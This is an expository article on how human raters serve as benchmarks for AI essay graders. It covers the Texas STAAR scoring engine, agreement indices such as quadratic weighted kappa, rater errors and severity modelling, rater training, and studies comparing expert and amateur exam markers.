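# Expert and Amateur Raters as Benchmarks for AI Grading

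## What human raters are used for when an AI grader is tested

An AI grader is a computer system that scores or ranks work, such as essays, exam answers or text from other AI systems. Some are programs that a testing company builds for one exam. Others are general language models, the technology behind chatbots, that use a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score. Developers usually test an AI grader by comparing its scores with those that human raters (whom exam boards also call markers or examiners) gave the same work. They take a close match as evidence that the AI grader works. The strength of that evidence depends on who the raters were, how they trained and whether anyone checked their accuracy.

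In spring 2024, an automated engine from Cambium Assessment scored about 3.2 million essays in STAAR, Texas's standardized school tests. Human raters also scored a random sample of about one essay in eleven, without seeing the engine's scores. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, agreement between engine and raters ran from 0.81 to 0.92 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The engine's score matched the raters' exactly on only 49 to 61% of the essays, depending on the question. The agency concluded that its mix of machine and human scoring was "accurate, reliable, and fair".

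That conclusion mattered because the engine's score was final for about seven essays in ten. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state would save $15 to 20 million a year on human scorers. A handout for schools, Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), lists as a misconception the view that the engine scores less accurately than people do. The corresponding "fact" is that, on essays from 2023, the engine matched human raters exactly at least as often as they matched each other. That agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the human scores were right.

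### From the raters to the agreement figure

In Texas, two raters read each sampled essay, and each gave it 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for language conventions. If their scores differed by more than a point on either quality, an expert rater read the essay, and the agency doubled the expert's score and used it in place of theirs. Otherwise, the agency added the two raters' scores. The result, out of 6 for ideas and 4 for conventions, is the benchmark score, the human score to which the AI grader is compared. The raters whose scores go into it form a panel, in this case of two.

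Cambium then compared the engine's scores with the benchmark scores for each question. It required an agreement index of at least 0.70 and an average engine score within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score. It set no minimum rate of exact matches for these combined scores.

Cambium had also trained the engine on human scores. If Texas raters share a habit, such as favoring long essays, the engine can learn it in training and then do well on the test because of it.

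Anyone who takes an AI grader's agreement with human raters as proof of good grading assumes that the raters score consistently and that they score the quality the test is meant to measure.

### Reliability, validity and the construct

Reliability is the consistency of scores across raters or occasions. In the Texas data, the two human raters gave the same score on a single quality to roughly 60 to 74% of essays, depending on the question. When Dallas schools asked for new scores on thousands of tests, about one-third went up, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The scoring engine may not account for all of these increases, since two people reading the same essay also often differ by a point. The tests were also not a random sample, because the district had requested the rescores.

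Some benchmarks have only one human score per essay, so there is no second rater to compare with. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on three sets of essays. One set, 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English, had this limitation.

Validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting the scores as measures of the construct. The construct is the quality the scores should capture, such as writing ability or medical accuracy. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, two raters who scored essays only by counting words would agree perfectly, but their scores would not measure writing ability.

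The word-counting example has some empirical support. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download and run) score 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. The correlation between essay length and score was 0.73 for the human raters and 0.42 for the typical model. Rangel and Davalos then built a scorer that used only length, with 100 human-scored essays to set the boundaries between score levels. On the same index as in Texas, it reached 0.688 on the remaining essays. The best of the 18 models, without any such adjustment, reached 0.604.

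A formula that cannot read an argument thus agreed with the raters better than any of these models did. The result shows that a scorer can reach a respectable agreement figure without measuring the construct. The raters were not necessarily wrong, since longer essays often have better developed arguments, which a rubric may properly reward. But Rangel and Davalos suggest that models giving less weight to length may be closer to what the rubric describes, in which case the better grader would agree less with the raters.

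Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that people and models may look aligned only because similar biases affect both. Collecting more agreement data of the same kind will not reveal this. Researchers have to examine how the human ratings are produced, and Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) accordingly treat validity as a property of the whole assessment system, including the writing tasks, the rubric and the training of raters.

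### Five things "qualified" can mean

Researchers often vouch for a benchmark by calling the raters qualified, trained or expert. These words can refer to five different facts.

- A credential, such as a degree or a teaching licence. It shows that an institution once approved the person, usually for something other than scoring.
- Subject knowledge. A doctor can spot a wrong dose that a careful lay reader would miss, and someone can know a subject well without a certificate in it.
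- Rating experience, in years or in number of scripts. It shows practice, though a rater whom nobody corrects can practise a mistake for years.
- Training on the rubric, usually with sample answers and an explanation of their scores. It shows that the rater has met the criteria.
- Accuracy on a qualification test, a set of pre-scored pieces that a rater must score accurately before being allowed to rate. Of the five, only this one measures how the person actually scores.

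Here, an expert is a rater with professional knowledge of the subject or of rating, and an amateur is a rater without it. These terms don't cover other differences between raters, such as familiarity with the rubric. A veteran English teacher may never have seen the rubric, and an amateur may have passed a hard qualification test on it.

Texas assigns scorers to a subject by experience and educational background, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). Scorers study "anchor" answers that illustrate each score, work through practice sets and then take a qualification set. Those who fail may not score. The document doesn't specify a minimum degree, years of experience or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell from it how strict the requirements are.

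Texas educators meet, discuss sample answers and agree on a score for each. The practice and qualification sets come from those meetings, so a rater's "accuracy" means agreement with a committee of educators. That is a sensible standard for a school test, but it is still human judgement, and the benchmark's validity depends as much on the committee as on the raters it qualifies.

Other papers often describe their raters more briefly. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) uses PERSUADE, a collection of American school essays that was later extended into the one Rangel and Davalos used. It describes the raters as "trained human coders" and refers readers to the collection's own documentation. The phrase alone establishes that the raters were trained, but nothing else on the list. Mathew and colleagues refer to scores from "English education experts"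 for the undergraduate essays in their study, which suggests subject knowledge and perhaps a credential, but leaves open whether anyone tested the experts' scoring.

### The agreement indices

Exact agreement is the share of pieces that the AI grader and the human scored the same. Adjacent agreement also counts scores one point apart. Both measures are easy to understand but also easy to inflate. In Rangel and Davalos's study, adjacent agreement ranged from 82 to 95%, while exact agreement ranged from 36 to 49%. Since 85% of the human scores were 2, 3 or 4 on a six-point scale, a model that gave every piece a 3 would have been within one point of the human score most of the time.

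Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version measures how well a straight line fits the relation, and Spearman's uses only the rank order. Neither can detect whether one scorer is consistently harsher than the other.

Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. If two raters each passed 90% of essays without reading them, they would be expected to agree on 82%. For raters with those pass rates, an observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.44. Plain kappa treats all mismatches equally, which suits categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic" but not essay scores, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

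Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the index in the Texas report, deals with this by squaring the distance between the scores:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (h_k - a_k)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} (h_k - a_m)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of essays, $h_k is the human's score for essay $k$, and $a_k$ is the AI grader's. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the two scores for the same essay. The denominator is the mean squared difference over all possible pairings of a human score with an AI score, which is the value expected if the scores were paired at random. Many papers write the index with a table of weights for each pair of score levels, which gives the same result.

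Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, which it estimates from all the scores pooled. It works with more than two raters and with missing scores, so it is useful when each member of a large panel rates only part of the work.

Suppose a human scores five essays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and an AI grader scores them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Every AI score is one point too high, so the mean squared difference is 1. Pairing each human score with each AI score gives 25 combinations, whose squared differences add up to 125, a mean of 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 minus the ratio of the first mean to the second, which here is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80.

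| Index | What it registers | Result for the five essays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Identical scores | 0% |
| Adjacent agreement | Scores no more than one point apart | 100% |
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | Scores rising and falling together | 1.0 |
| Cohen's kappa | Identical scores, corrected for chance | −0.19 |
| QWK | Squared distance, relative to chance | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared distances | Squared distance, relative to the pooled scores | 0.80 |

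One could truthfully report this AI grader as perfect, as very good or as worse than chance. It never once gave the right score.

Suppose a different AI grader gives the same essays 2, 2, 3, 4, 4. Three scores are exactly right and QWK rises to 0.86, but the two weakest essays now have the same score, and so do the two best. Subtracting a point from each score corrects the earlier grader completely, but no such adjustment can correct this one. Rangel and Davalos found this bunching toward the middle in every open-weight model they tested. Essays the raters scored 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays they scored 1 got 2.15.

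The indices diverge in much the same way on real data. On 1,783 essays with two human scores each, Mathew and colleagues found that the raters agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.72. The language model Llama 3 reached a correlation of 0.57 with one of the raters but a QWK of only 0.30. Its scores followed the rater's ordering of the essays fairly well but matched the actual scores poorly.

By a common rule, a QWK above 0.70 is acceptable for exams in actual use and one above 0.80 is strong. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) repeats this rule and credits it to a 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues. An engine can meet the rule and still give many pupils a score that differs from the benchmark. For the ideas score in grade 8, the Texas Education Agency reported a QWK of 0.90, but the engine matched the benchmark score on only 54% of those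 essays, missing by one point on 38% and by more on 8%. The QWK stays high because the scores spread widely over a seven-level scale. Going by the published standard deviations, pairing scores at random would give a mean squared difference of about 7.6, while a one-point miss has a squared difference of only 1. That one point may still matter a great deal to a pupil near a boundary. Texas now automatically rescores essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, according to the agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*.

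### How widespread the practice is

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, found 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 that compared language models with human raters on essays. Forty reported QWK and 20 reported a correlation. The QWK values ranged from −0.10 to 0.97. After setting aside the extreme values at both ends, Li and colleagues put most of them roughly between 0.30 and 0.80.

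They were right not to calculate an average, because the studies were too different to pool. Some gave only their best result, others gave a mean or a range, and a few gave dozens of values for different models and instructions. Small changes in set-up also made a large difference. In one study, adding example essays to the instructions raised the figure for the chatbot Bard from −0.10 to 0.32, and for ChatGPT from 0.14 to 0.53. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) was able to combine 890 QWK values for children's short answers because they all concerned the same ten questions.

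Most of the evidence Li and colleagues collected is also about old models, with GPT-4 in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22. The strongest recent models do better. On a subset of 50 essays, Rangel and Davalos measured a QWK of 0.748 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, about the same as the 0.745 between human raters on the full set of essays. With so few essays, the plausible range for the model's QWK is 0.59 to 0.85.

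Human judgements are also used to test AI graders outside schools. Bavaresco and colleagues assembled 20 sets of them, covering more than 70,000 items, on translations, summaries, dialogue, toxicity and other subjects. Some of the judgements came from experts and the rest from non-experts. To compare AI judgements with the human ones, the team used Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for grades.

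In all of these comparisons, the human scores serve as the correct answer. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* treats QWK against human raters as, in effect, a measure of accuracy. But human scores contain errors, and *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) uses those errors to derive a ceiling on the QWK that any AI grader can reach. Li and colleagues found that many studies gave too little evidence of human reliability to distinguish a weak model from poor human rating.

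## How raters arrive at a score and what training changes

Human scores contain errors partly because a rubric settles only some of the judgements a rater makes. Raters read the piece, notice things about it, decide which of the rubric's descriptions fit and choose a score, and they differ at each step. Much of the evidence comes from think-aloud studies, in which raters voice their thoughts as they score and researchers classify the remarks. This method doesn't capture thoughts that raters leave unspoken.

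### From first reading to score

In *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, Wolfe (2005) brought together his studies of 36 raters who scored 24 stories by American tenth-graders on a six-point scale. All 36 had taken the same training. Wolfe ranked a larger pool of raters by how closely their scores matched those of other raters, then drew 12 each from the top, middle and bottom thirds. He therefore compared high-agreement with low-agreement raters, not veterans with novices, and a high-agreement rater may simply share the majority's errors.

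In Wolfe's account, a rater builds a mental picture of the text while reading and then scores that picture. The high-agreement raters almost always finished the story before deciding on a score, averaging 0.42 early decisions each. Raters in the middle and low-agreement groups averaged 8.33 and 6.33, more often deciding on a score partway through and revising it as they read on.

The groups also differed in when they commented. Among high-agreement raters, 57% of evaluative remarks came between finishing the text and giving the score, and only 6% interrupted the reading. In the other groups, about a third came at the end and a quarter or more interrupted the reading. Low-agreement raters also pointed more often to particular details, such as one misspelled word. All three groups mentioned about three and a half of the four qualities Wolfe tracked, which doesn't support his conclusion that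 the best raters attended to a wider range of qualities.

Experienced raters do not necessarily follow a rubric more closely than novices. In *Using Verbal Reports to Explore Rater Perceptual Processes in Scoring*, Joe, Harmes and Hickerson (2011) compared eight faculty experts with eight undergraduates scoring speeches, all trained on a rubric that listed 39 features. According to *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, an article for language teachers, the undergraduates at first kept to the listed features more consistently, while the faculty more often brought in considerations of their own. Over time, the undergraduates paid more attention to things the rubric left out, such as whether the speaker used note cards. The groups were very small, but if this drift is typical, a test at the end of training would miss it.

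Much of what experienced raters notice falls under the rubric's headings. In a 1990 study by Alister Cumming, 20 of the 28 kinds of comment that raters made concerned content, language or organisation, the three qualities they had to score. The rest were about managing their own work. *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks* (Cumming, Kantor and Powers, 2001) compared experienced teachers of English as a second language with experienced assessors of native speakers' writing. Both groups made the same kinds of decision in similar proportions when scoring essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Do experience and text quality matter for raters' decision-making behaviors?*, a think-aloud study of 28 raters at Turkish universities, found that essay quality had a large effect on how raters reached their decisions.

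Matching those observations to the rubric is difficult. In Wolfe's study, even high-agreement raters used the rubric's own vocabulary in only 47% of their evaluative comments, compared with 34% in the other two groups. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, shows why. He recorded four trained and experienced raters on a test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They formed a strong overall impression on first reading, then had to reconcile it with the details of the text and with a rubric that did not cover everything they found there. Lumley calls the way they did this "somewhat indeterminate".

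The raters' scores still correlated at 0.71 to 0.91, depending on the pair, on texts Lumley had chosen because their earlier scores were surprising. Raters can evidently agree quite well even when the rubric's wording does not determine the score.

Raters may score a piece partly by comparing it with others they remember. Davis, in *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, had 20 experienced English teachers score recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test. A teacher's score for one answer correlated slightly with the score they had given the previous answer. The more accurate and consistent teachers replayed the pre-scored examples more often and took longer to decide. But when Davis played the teachers two answers and asked whether they deserved the same score, the teachers told speakers apart less well than when they scored each answer alone. Many found it tiring to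 hold the first recording in mind.

### The main rater errors

Suppose an expert panel has settled on scores of 1 to 6 for six essays, and three raters then score the same essays.

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D | Essay E | Essay F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Severe rater | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Rater who bunches scores | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
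| Inconsistent rater | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3.5 |

Severity is a tendency to score lower than other raters, and leniency is the opposite. The severe rater here scores each essay a point too low, unless the essay already deserves the lowest score. The second rater bunches scores near the middle of the scale, a pattern called central tendency that Rangel and Davalos also found in language models. As a result, weak writers score too high and strong writers too low. The inconsistent rater scores some essays too high and others too low without any pattern, so no adjustment can correct the scores. A supervisor who looked only at averages would fault the severe rater and pass the other two.

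Halo is an error in which one impression, often of a single striking feature, influences all the scores a rater gives on separate criteria. Suppose an essay deserves 5 for ideas, 4 for organisation and 2 for grammar. A rater impressed by the ideas might give it 5, 5 and 4. The total rises from 11 to 14, and the writer doesn't learn that the grammar is weak. People who write well in one respect often write well in others, so similar scores across criteria don't prove halo.

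An analytic rubric has a separate score for each criterion. A holistic rubric has only one overall score, which may hide an error that comparing separate scores could reveal.

### Separating a rater's severity from the quality of the work

In live scoring, raters mostly read different essays. A rater with a low average may be severe or may have had a weak batch. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, give the example of a 3 from one judge that is really closer to a 5 from another. The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical method for estimating such differences. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by Thomas Eckes of the institute behind the German exam TestDaF, gives this version for essays scored on several criteria:

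$$\ln\left(\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}}\right) = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

- $p_{nijk}$ is the probability that writer $n$ receives score $k$ on criterion $i$ from rater $j$, and $p_{nij(k-1)}$ is the probability of the next score down. The left side is the natural logarithm of their ratio, in units called logits.
- $\theta_n$ is the writer's proficiency. It is the quantity the exam is meant to measure.
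- $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion. Grammar may be harder to score well on than general impression.
- $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity.
- $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from score $k-1$ to score $k$.

A computer program estimates all of these at once from the full set of scores. This requires the raters' work to overlap, directly or through a chain of other raters. In the guide's example, two raters read each essay, and one additional rater scored two essays from each of the other raters' piles.

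That example covers 307 people who took TestDaF and 18 raters, all specialists in German as a foreign language whom the exam's organisers had trained and monitored. The raters' severity still ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. The exam had only four levels. If a rater of average severity would be equally likely to place an essay at either of two neighbouring levels, the formula gives the most severe rater an 8% chance of awarding the higher one and the most lenient rater a 90% chance, assuming each awards one of the two.

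Some differences in severity did not show in the raw averages. Two raters had almost identical averages, 3.45 and 3.48 on a scale coded from 2 to 5. After adjustment for the essays each had read, their averages were 3.15 and 3.94, because one had scored stronger essays severely and the other had scored weaker essays leniently. Another pair's scores correlated at 0.66, but the two raters chose the same level for only 5 of 21 essays, and the same rater gave the higher score in all 16 disagreements.

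The model also measures each rater's consistency. The program predicts each score from the model's estimates, then compares how much the rater's actual scores depart from the predictions with the expected amount of scatter. A ratio of 1 means the two match. A much higher ratio points to inconsistency, and a much lower one to scores that vary too little, often because of bunching. Jiao, Song and Lee, who entered ten language models into the analysis as additional raters in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2025), give 0.5 to 1.5 as the usual acceptable range. All 18 TestDaF raters fell within this range, so each was reasonably consistent, although they were still far from interchangeable.

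This model measures each rater's severity relative to the panel's average, which the program sets to zero, so if every rater is too lenient, or every rater overvalues long essays, the output will not show it. Wolfe and Chiu (1997), in *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model*, tested the method on simulated scores with errors built in. The method could identify raters who differed from the pool, but Wolfe and Chiu did not determine how large the difference must be for the method to detect it.

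### How testing organisations train raters

Professional training usually begins with a trainer going through the rubric and explaining what phrases such as "adequate range" mean for the task. Then, as in Texas, the trainees study examples of each score and practise on further responses. The examples come with notes on why they earned their scores, and the trainees learn the agreed score for each practice response, ideally straight away, so that they can see where their judgement differs.

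Raters then take a qualification test, and the pass mark can be lower than an outsider would guess. On a six-point scale, a testing organisation may require a rater to match the agreed score exactly on only 25 of 50 essays and to miss by more than one point on no more than two. Certified raters can still disagree. In a study by Jiao and colleagues, two certified raters of the American AP Chinese exam scored 30 responses to each of four writing tasks, and the QWK between their overall scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across the tasks.

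Programmes continue to check raters once live scoring starts. Many give raters a short calibration test before each shift and turn away those who fail. They also mix pre-scored responses in with the ordinary ones, so raters cannot tell when someone is checking them. This can catch the kind of drift that Joe and colleagues saw in their undergraduates. Supervisors rescore a sample of each rater's work, investigate large disagreements between raters, and retrain or remove people whose scores remain inaccurate. Wolfe lists most of these measures and adds that differences between raters persist despite them.

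The format of the initial training may matter less than its content. Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 raters to train either alone or in a more expensive group format with discussion. All 66 then scored the same 50 essays, and those who trained alone matched the expert scores as well as those who trained in a group.

Some trainers think that starting with the rubric, as is usual, is part of the problem. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes an alternative that takes two to four hours. Raters first write down what they notice in an essay, then match their notes to the rubric's descriptions, and only later see the numerical scores. Nobody has yet tested whether this works better. The article also describes a much longer programme from 2012, in which 13 novices spent two months scoring and helped to rewrite the rubric. Agreement rose when they used the revised version, though it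 is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the new wording rather than from practice.

### What training changes

A common summary of the research is that training makes each rater more consistent but does less to remove differences in severity between raters. This summary rests largely on *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998), in which eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters scored overlapping sets from a pool of 60 essays, before and after training. The essays came from an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles, and were scored on content, rhetorical control and language. Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards, the two groups were closer together and most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

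The study had only sixteen raters, and all of them took the training, so it cannot separate the effect of training from that of practice. Other evidence supports the finding about severity, however. The TestDaF raters were consistent after training but differed widely in severity. In 2005 Eckes cited several other studies in which such differences remained after training, and one in which they persisted within groups of raters for three years.

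Davis's results fit the summary less well. His 20 teachers scored 100 spoken answers in each of four sessions over about three weeks. In the first session they had examples with scores attached but no training or rubric, and their severity and consistency were already typical of working exams. They then studied the rubric and practised with feedback, after which they agreed more with one another and with the reference scores. Training had little inconsistency left to remove in this group, and its benefit was greater agreement between raters, which, according to the summary, training does little to improve.

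These findings are compatible if the effect of training depends on how raters score beforehand. Novices are often inconsistent, so they have the most room to improve in consistency. Experienced teachers may already apply a stable standard of their own, which training can move closer to other raters' standards. The claim that training improves consistency more than it reduces differences in severity is also hard to test exactly, because the Rasch model measures severity in logits and consistency as a ratio. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that differences in severity usually remain after training and can be large.

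The rubric also affects how much a rater's experience appears to matter. According to *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, Khaled Barkaoui found in 2011 that novice and experienced raters were closer in severity when they used an analytic rubric than when they used a holistic one. A likely reason is that a holistic rubric leaves raters to decide how to weigh a weak argument against good grammar, and novices may weigh them differently. When a study finds a large gap between novice and experienced raters, the rubric may therefore explain part of it.

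Most of these experiments lasted days or weeks. Progress over a whole training programme may be less steady, as *How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) describes a U-shaped learning curve, in which performance dips before it recovers. In *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, Choi and Wolfe (2020) followed new raters as they began live scoring. These raters became more accurate on average as they gained experience, though some improved much more than others, whereas Davis's teachers had gained only a little from the sessions after their training. An additional training session with a mentor raised accuracy on the calibration essays by about six percent.

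The gain was smaller on the monitoring essays, which are scored in advance and given to raters during live scoring. Choi and Wolfe attribute the difference to the calibration test, which raters had to pass before they could score that day. The test had already excluded most of the least accurate raters, with or without the additional session, so there was less inaccuracy left for the additional training to correct.

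## Trained amateurs and professional examiners in exam marking

Exam boards have traditionally chosen raters by their credentials, then trained and tested them. In the 2000s AQA, an English exam board, asked for a relevant degree and at least three terms of recent teaching. Meadows and Billington attributed such criteria largely to custom and practice. By then England was running short of teachers willing to mark, and on-screen marking let boards send individual questions to different people, so some boards hired non-teachers. When newspapers reported in 2005 that non-teachers had marked parts of a religious studies exam, the board responsible had to assure the public that they were suitably qualified. Researchers then set out to measure how much the credentials mattered. Many of them worked for exam bodies, which stood to gain from a wider pool of raters.

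### English papers marked by graduates, teachers and examiners

For *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird had 57 people mark a national English test for 14-year-olds. Seventeen were English graduates who had never taught or marked, and 16 were trainee teachers. Another 15 had taught for at least three years but never marked for an exam board, and nine had marked this test in earlier years. Everyone took the usual two days of training, sent practice papers to a supervisor and then marked the same 98 pupils' work. Royal-Dawson and Baird compared these marks with those of the chief marker, who had more experience of the test than any other senior examiner.

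| Comparison with the chief marker | English graduates | Trainee teachers | Teachers | Experienced markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, whole test | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation, Shakespeare reading task | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, Shakespeare writing task | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pupils given the same overall level | 59% | 61% | 63% | 59% |
| Average gap in marks, out of 100 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |

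The experienced markers ranked the pupils more like the chief marker than the graduates did. The difference was statistically significant on the whole test and on both Shakespeare tasks, but not on the other reading and writing questions. Yet the experienced markers gave pupils the chief marker's level no more often than the graduates did. Correlation ignores severity, so a marker who is consistently a few points too harsh can rank pupils as the chief marker does and still put some of them a level too low. The groups did not differ significantly in levels or in the average gap, but with only nine experienced markers, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

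Individual graduates also varied widely. On the Shakespeare writing task, their correlations with the chief marker ranged from 0.53 to 0.84, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for the experienced markers. Requiring marking experience would have excluded the graduate at 0.53, but also the one at 0.84, who agreed with the chief marker about as closely as the best experienced marker did.

Royal-Dawson and Baird suspect that teachers did better on Shakespeare because they knew how schools taught the plays and what to expect from pupils of that age. An English graduate may know the plays well and still lack that knowledge.

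*The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) reports a much larger comparison on GCSE English, a national exam for 16-year-olds. The 359 raters, who marked 199 part-scripts, were 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. Overall, the four groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but not more consistent than the trainee teachers. Some undergraduates still marked as well as the best examiners.

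The groups also had trouble with different questions. NFER, an English research foundation, reviewed Meadows and Billington's work in 2013 for the exam regulator Ofqual. It reported that trainee teachers marked short answers as reliably as experienced examiners, while the examiners were the most reliable on longer ones. However, length is only a rough guide, because Meadows and Billington found that surface features such as the maximum mark did not predict which questions a group would find difficult. Training also had mixed effects. On some questions, it seemed to make the more experienced raters cautious, so they bunched their marks in the middle.

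QCA, then England's curriculum agency, concluded from a 2007 study by Meadows and Billington that exam boards had no justifiable reason to consider examiners' backgrounds when recruiting them. If NFER's account is right, that conclusion is too strong for questions with long answers.

### Which questions need subject knowledge

Science papers contrast usefully with English papers because many of their questions have one right answer. Suto and Nádas (2007), in *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, compared experienced examiners in GCSE maths and physics with graduates in those subjects who had never taught or marked. The groups differed significantly in accuracy on one of 20 maths questions and two of 13 physics questions. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such differences among 33 questions, so these results give little evidence that experience helped.

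However, the graduates, like the examiners, attended a standardisation meeting where they went over their marking with the principal examiner, who was in charge of the paper. The meeting improved the graduates' accuracy much more than the examiners', especially on the harder questions. Suto and Nádas also asked raters how confident they were, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In physics, the more confident examiners were more accurate after the main marking, but the more confident graduates were less accurate.

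Both groups in that study had a relevant degree, so it could not show whether the degree mattered. For *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, Suto and Nádas (2008) recruited five groups of seven to nine people to mark 23 questions from an international biology exam for 16-year-olds. Each person marked 50 answers to each question. Experienced examiners gave the same mark as the principal examiner 94% of the time, biology teachers 92%, biology graduates 89%, graduates in other subjects 88% and people without a degree 87%.

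Nearly all the difference came from ten of the questions. The other 13 needed only simple marking strategies, such as looking for a letter, number or word listed in the mark scheme, and every group marked them almost perfectly. The ten harder questions required raters to evaluate what a pupil had written, for example by working out whether an unexpected answer was a valid alternative. All the groups were less accurate on these, and people without a degree were the least accurate.

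Suto and Nádas conclude that education matters more than experience. In their statistical models, a rater's highest level of education in any subject best predicted accuracy on the harder questions, followed by education in a relevant subject, teaching experience, and marking experience. The raw averages do not obviously support this conclusion, since examiners beat biology graduates by five percentage points, while graduates in other subjects beat non-graduates by only one. Suto and Nádas say that raters with marking experience also tended to be more highly educated, which accounts for much of their apparent advantage. The exact ranking of predictors is uncertain because there were only about 40 raters and their characteristics overlapped.

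Their explanation is still plausible. Marking a biology answer largely means following a mark scheme as its author intended, and people may learn to do that in any degree course. However, according to NFER, Suto and colleagues found in a fuller 2011 account of the biology work that some people with only school qualifications could learn to mark certain questions accurately with the right training. They also found that experience helped more on questions that needed complex marking strategies.

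*Examiner characteristics* (Whitehouse, 2019), an article for AQA's research centre, describes an analysis of an English literature exam in which pupils chose one of 18 questions, each about a particular text. Examiners who taught the text in question marked no more accurately than those who did not, but examiners who taught more texts were more accurate. Each additional text brought an examiner's mark about 0.27 marks closer to a senior examiner's, on an essay worth 40, so an examiner who taught five texts would be about one mark closer than an examiner who taught one. Whitehouse suggests that people who teach many texts look for skills that apply to all of them, while people who teach few may favour particular interpretations.

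Royal-Dawson and Baird propose sorting questions by whether the mark scheme can list all acceptable answers and by how far the question depends on a particular course. If the mark scheme can list the answers, a machine or any trained person can mark them. If it can't, the marker needs to know the subject, and needs to be a teacher if the question also depends heavily on the course. They admit that it is hard to judge in advance how far a question depends on the course. An exam board may learn that a question depends on classroom knowledge only when non-teachers mark it badly.

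### Crowdworkers who passed a qualification test

The amateurs in these experiments were mostly students or graduates recruited for their education. Attali (2016), in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, instead recruited crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk without requiring any qualifications. Forty-eight of them trained by scoring 20 essays from a college-level writing test on a six-point scale, and saw the correct score after each essay. The training took 32 minutes on average, with no instructor or discussion.

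The same 20 essays served as the qualification test. A trainee earned three points for an exact match and one for a score one point off, and needed 38 out of 60 to pass, for example from ten exact matches and eight scores one point off. Of the 48 trainees, 18 passed, and 14 of those went on to score another 100 essays. Attali compared them with 16 professional raters, each of whom had scored thousands of essays from this exam.

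The new raters and the professionals gave similar average scores. The new raters differed less from one another in severity, which accounted for 5% of the variation in their scores, compared with 10% for the professionals. But more of the variation in their scores was unexplained, 34% compared with 27%. Their median correlation with the reference scores was 0.77, below the professionals' 0.88. That comparison favours the professionals, because each essay's reference score was the average of the professionals' own 16 scores.

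Attali used a second essay by each writer as a fairer test. If the professionals were better at detecting writing ability, their scores on the first essay should have predicted performance on the second more closely. The groups did not differ significantly on this, or in how well their scores matched those on a test of reading and verbal reasoning. The new raters' scores also depended less on essay length than the professionals' did, so the new raters had not relied on word count as a shortcut.

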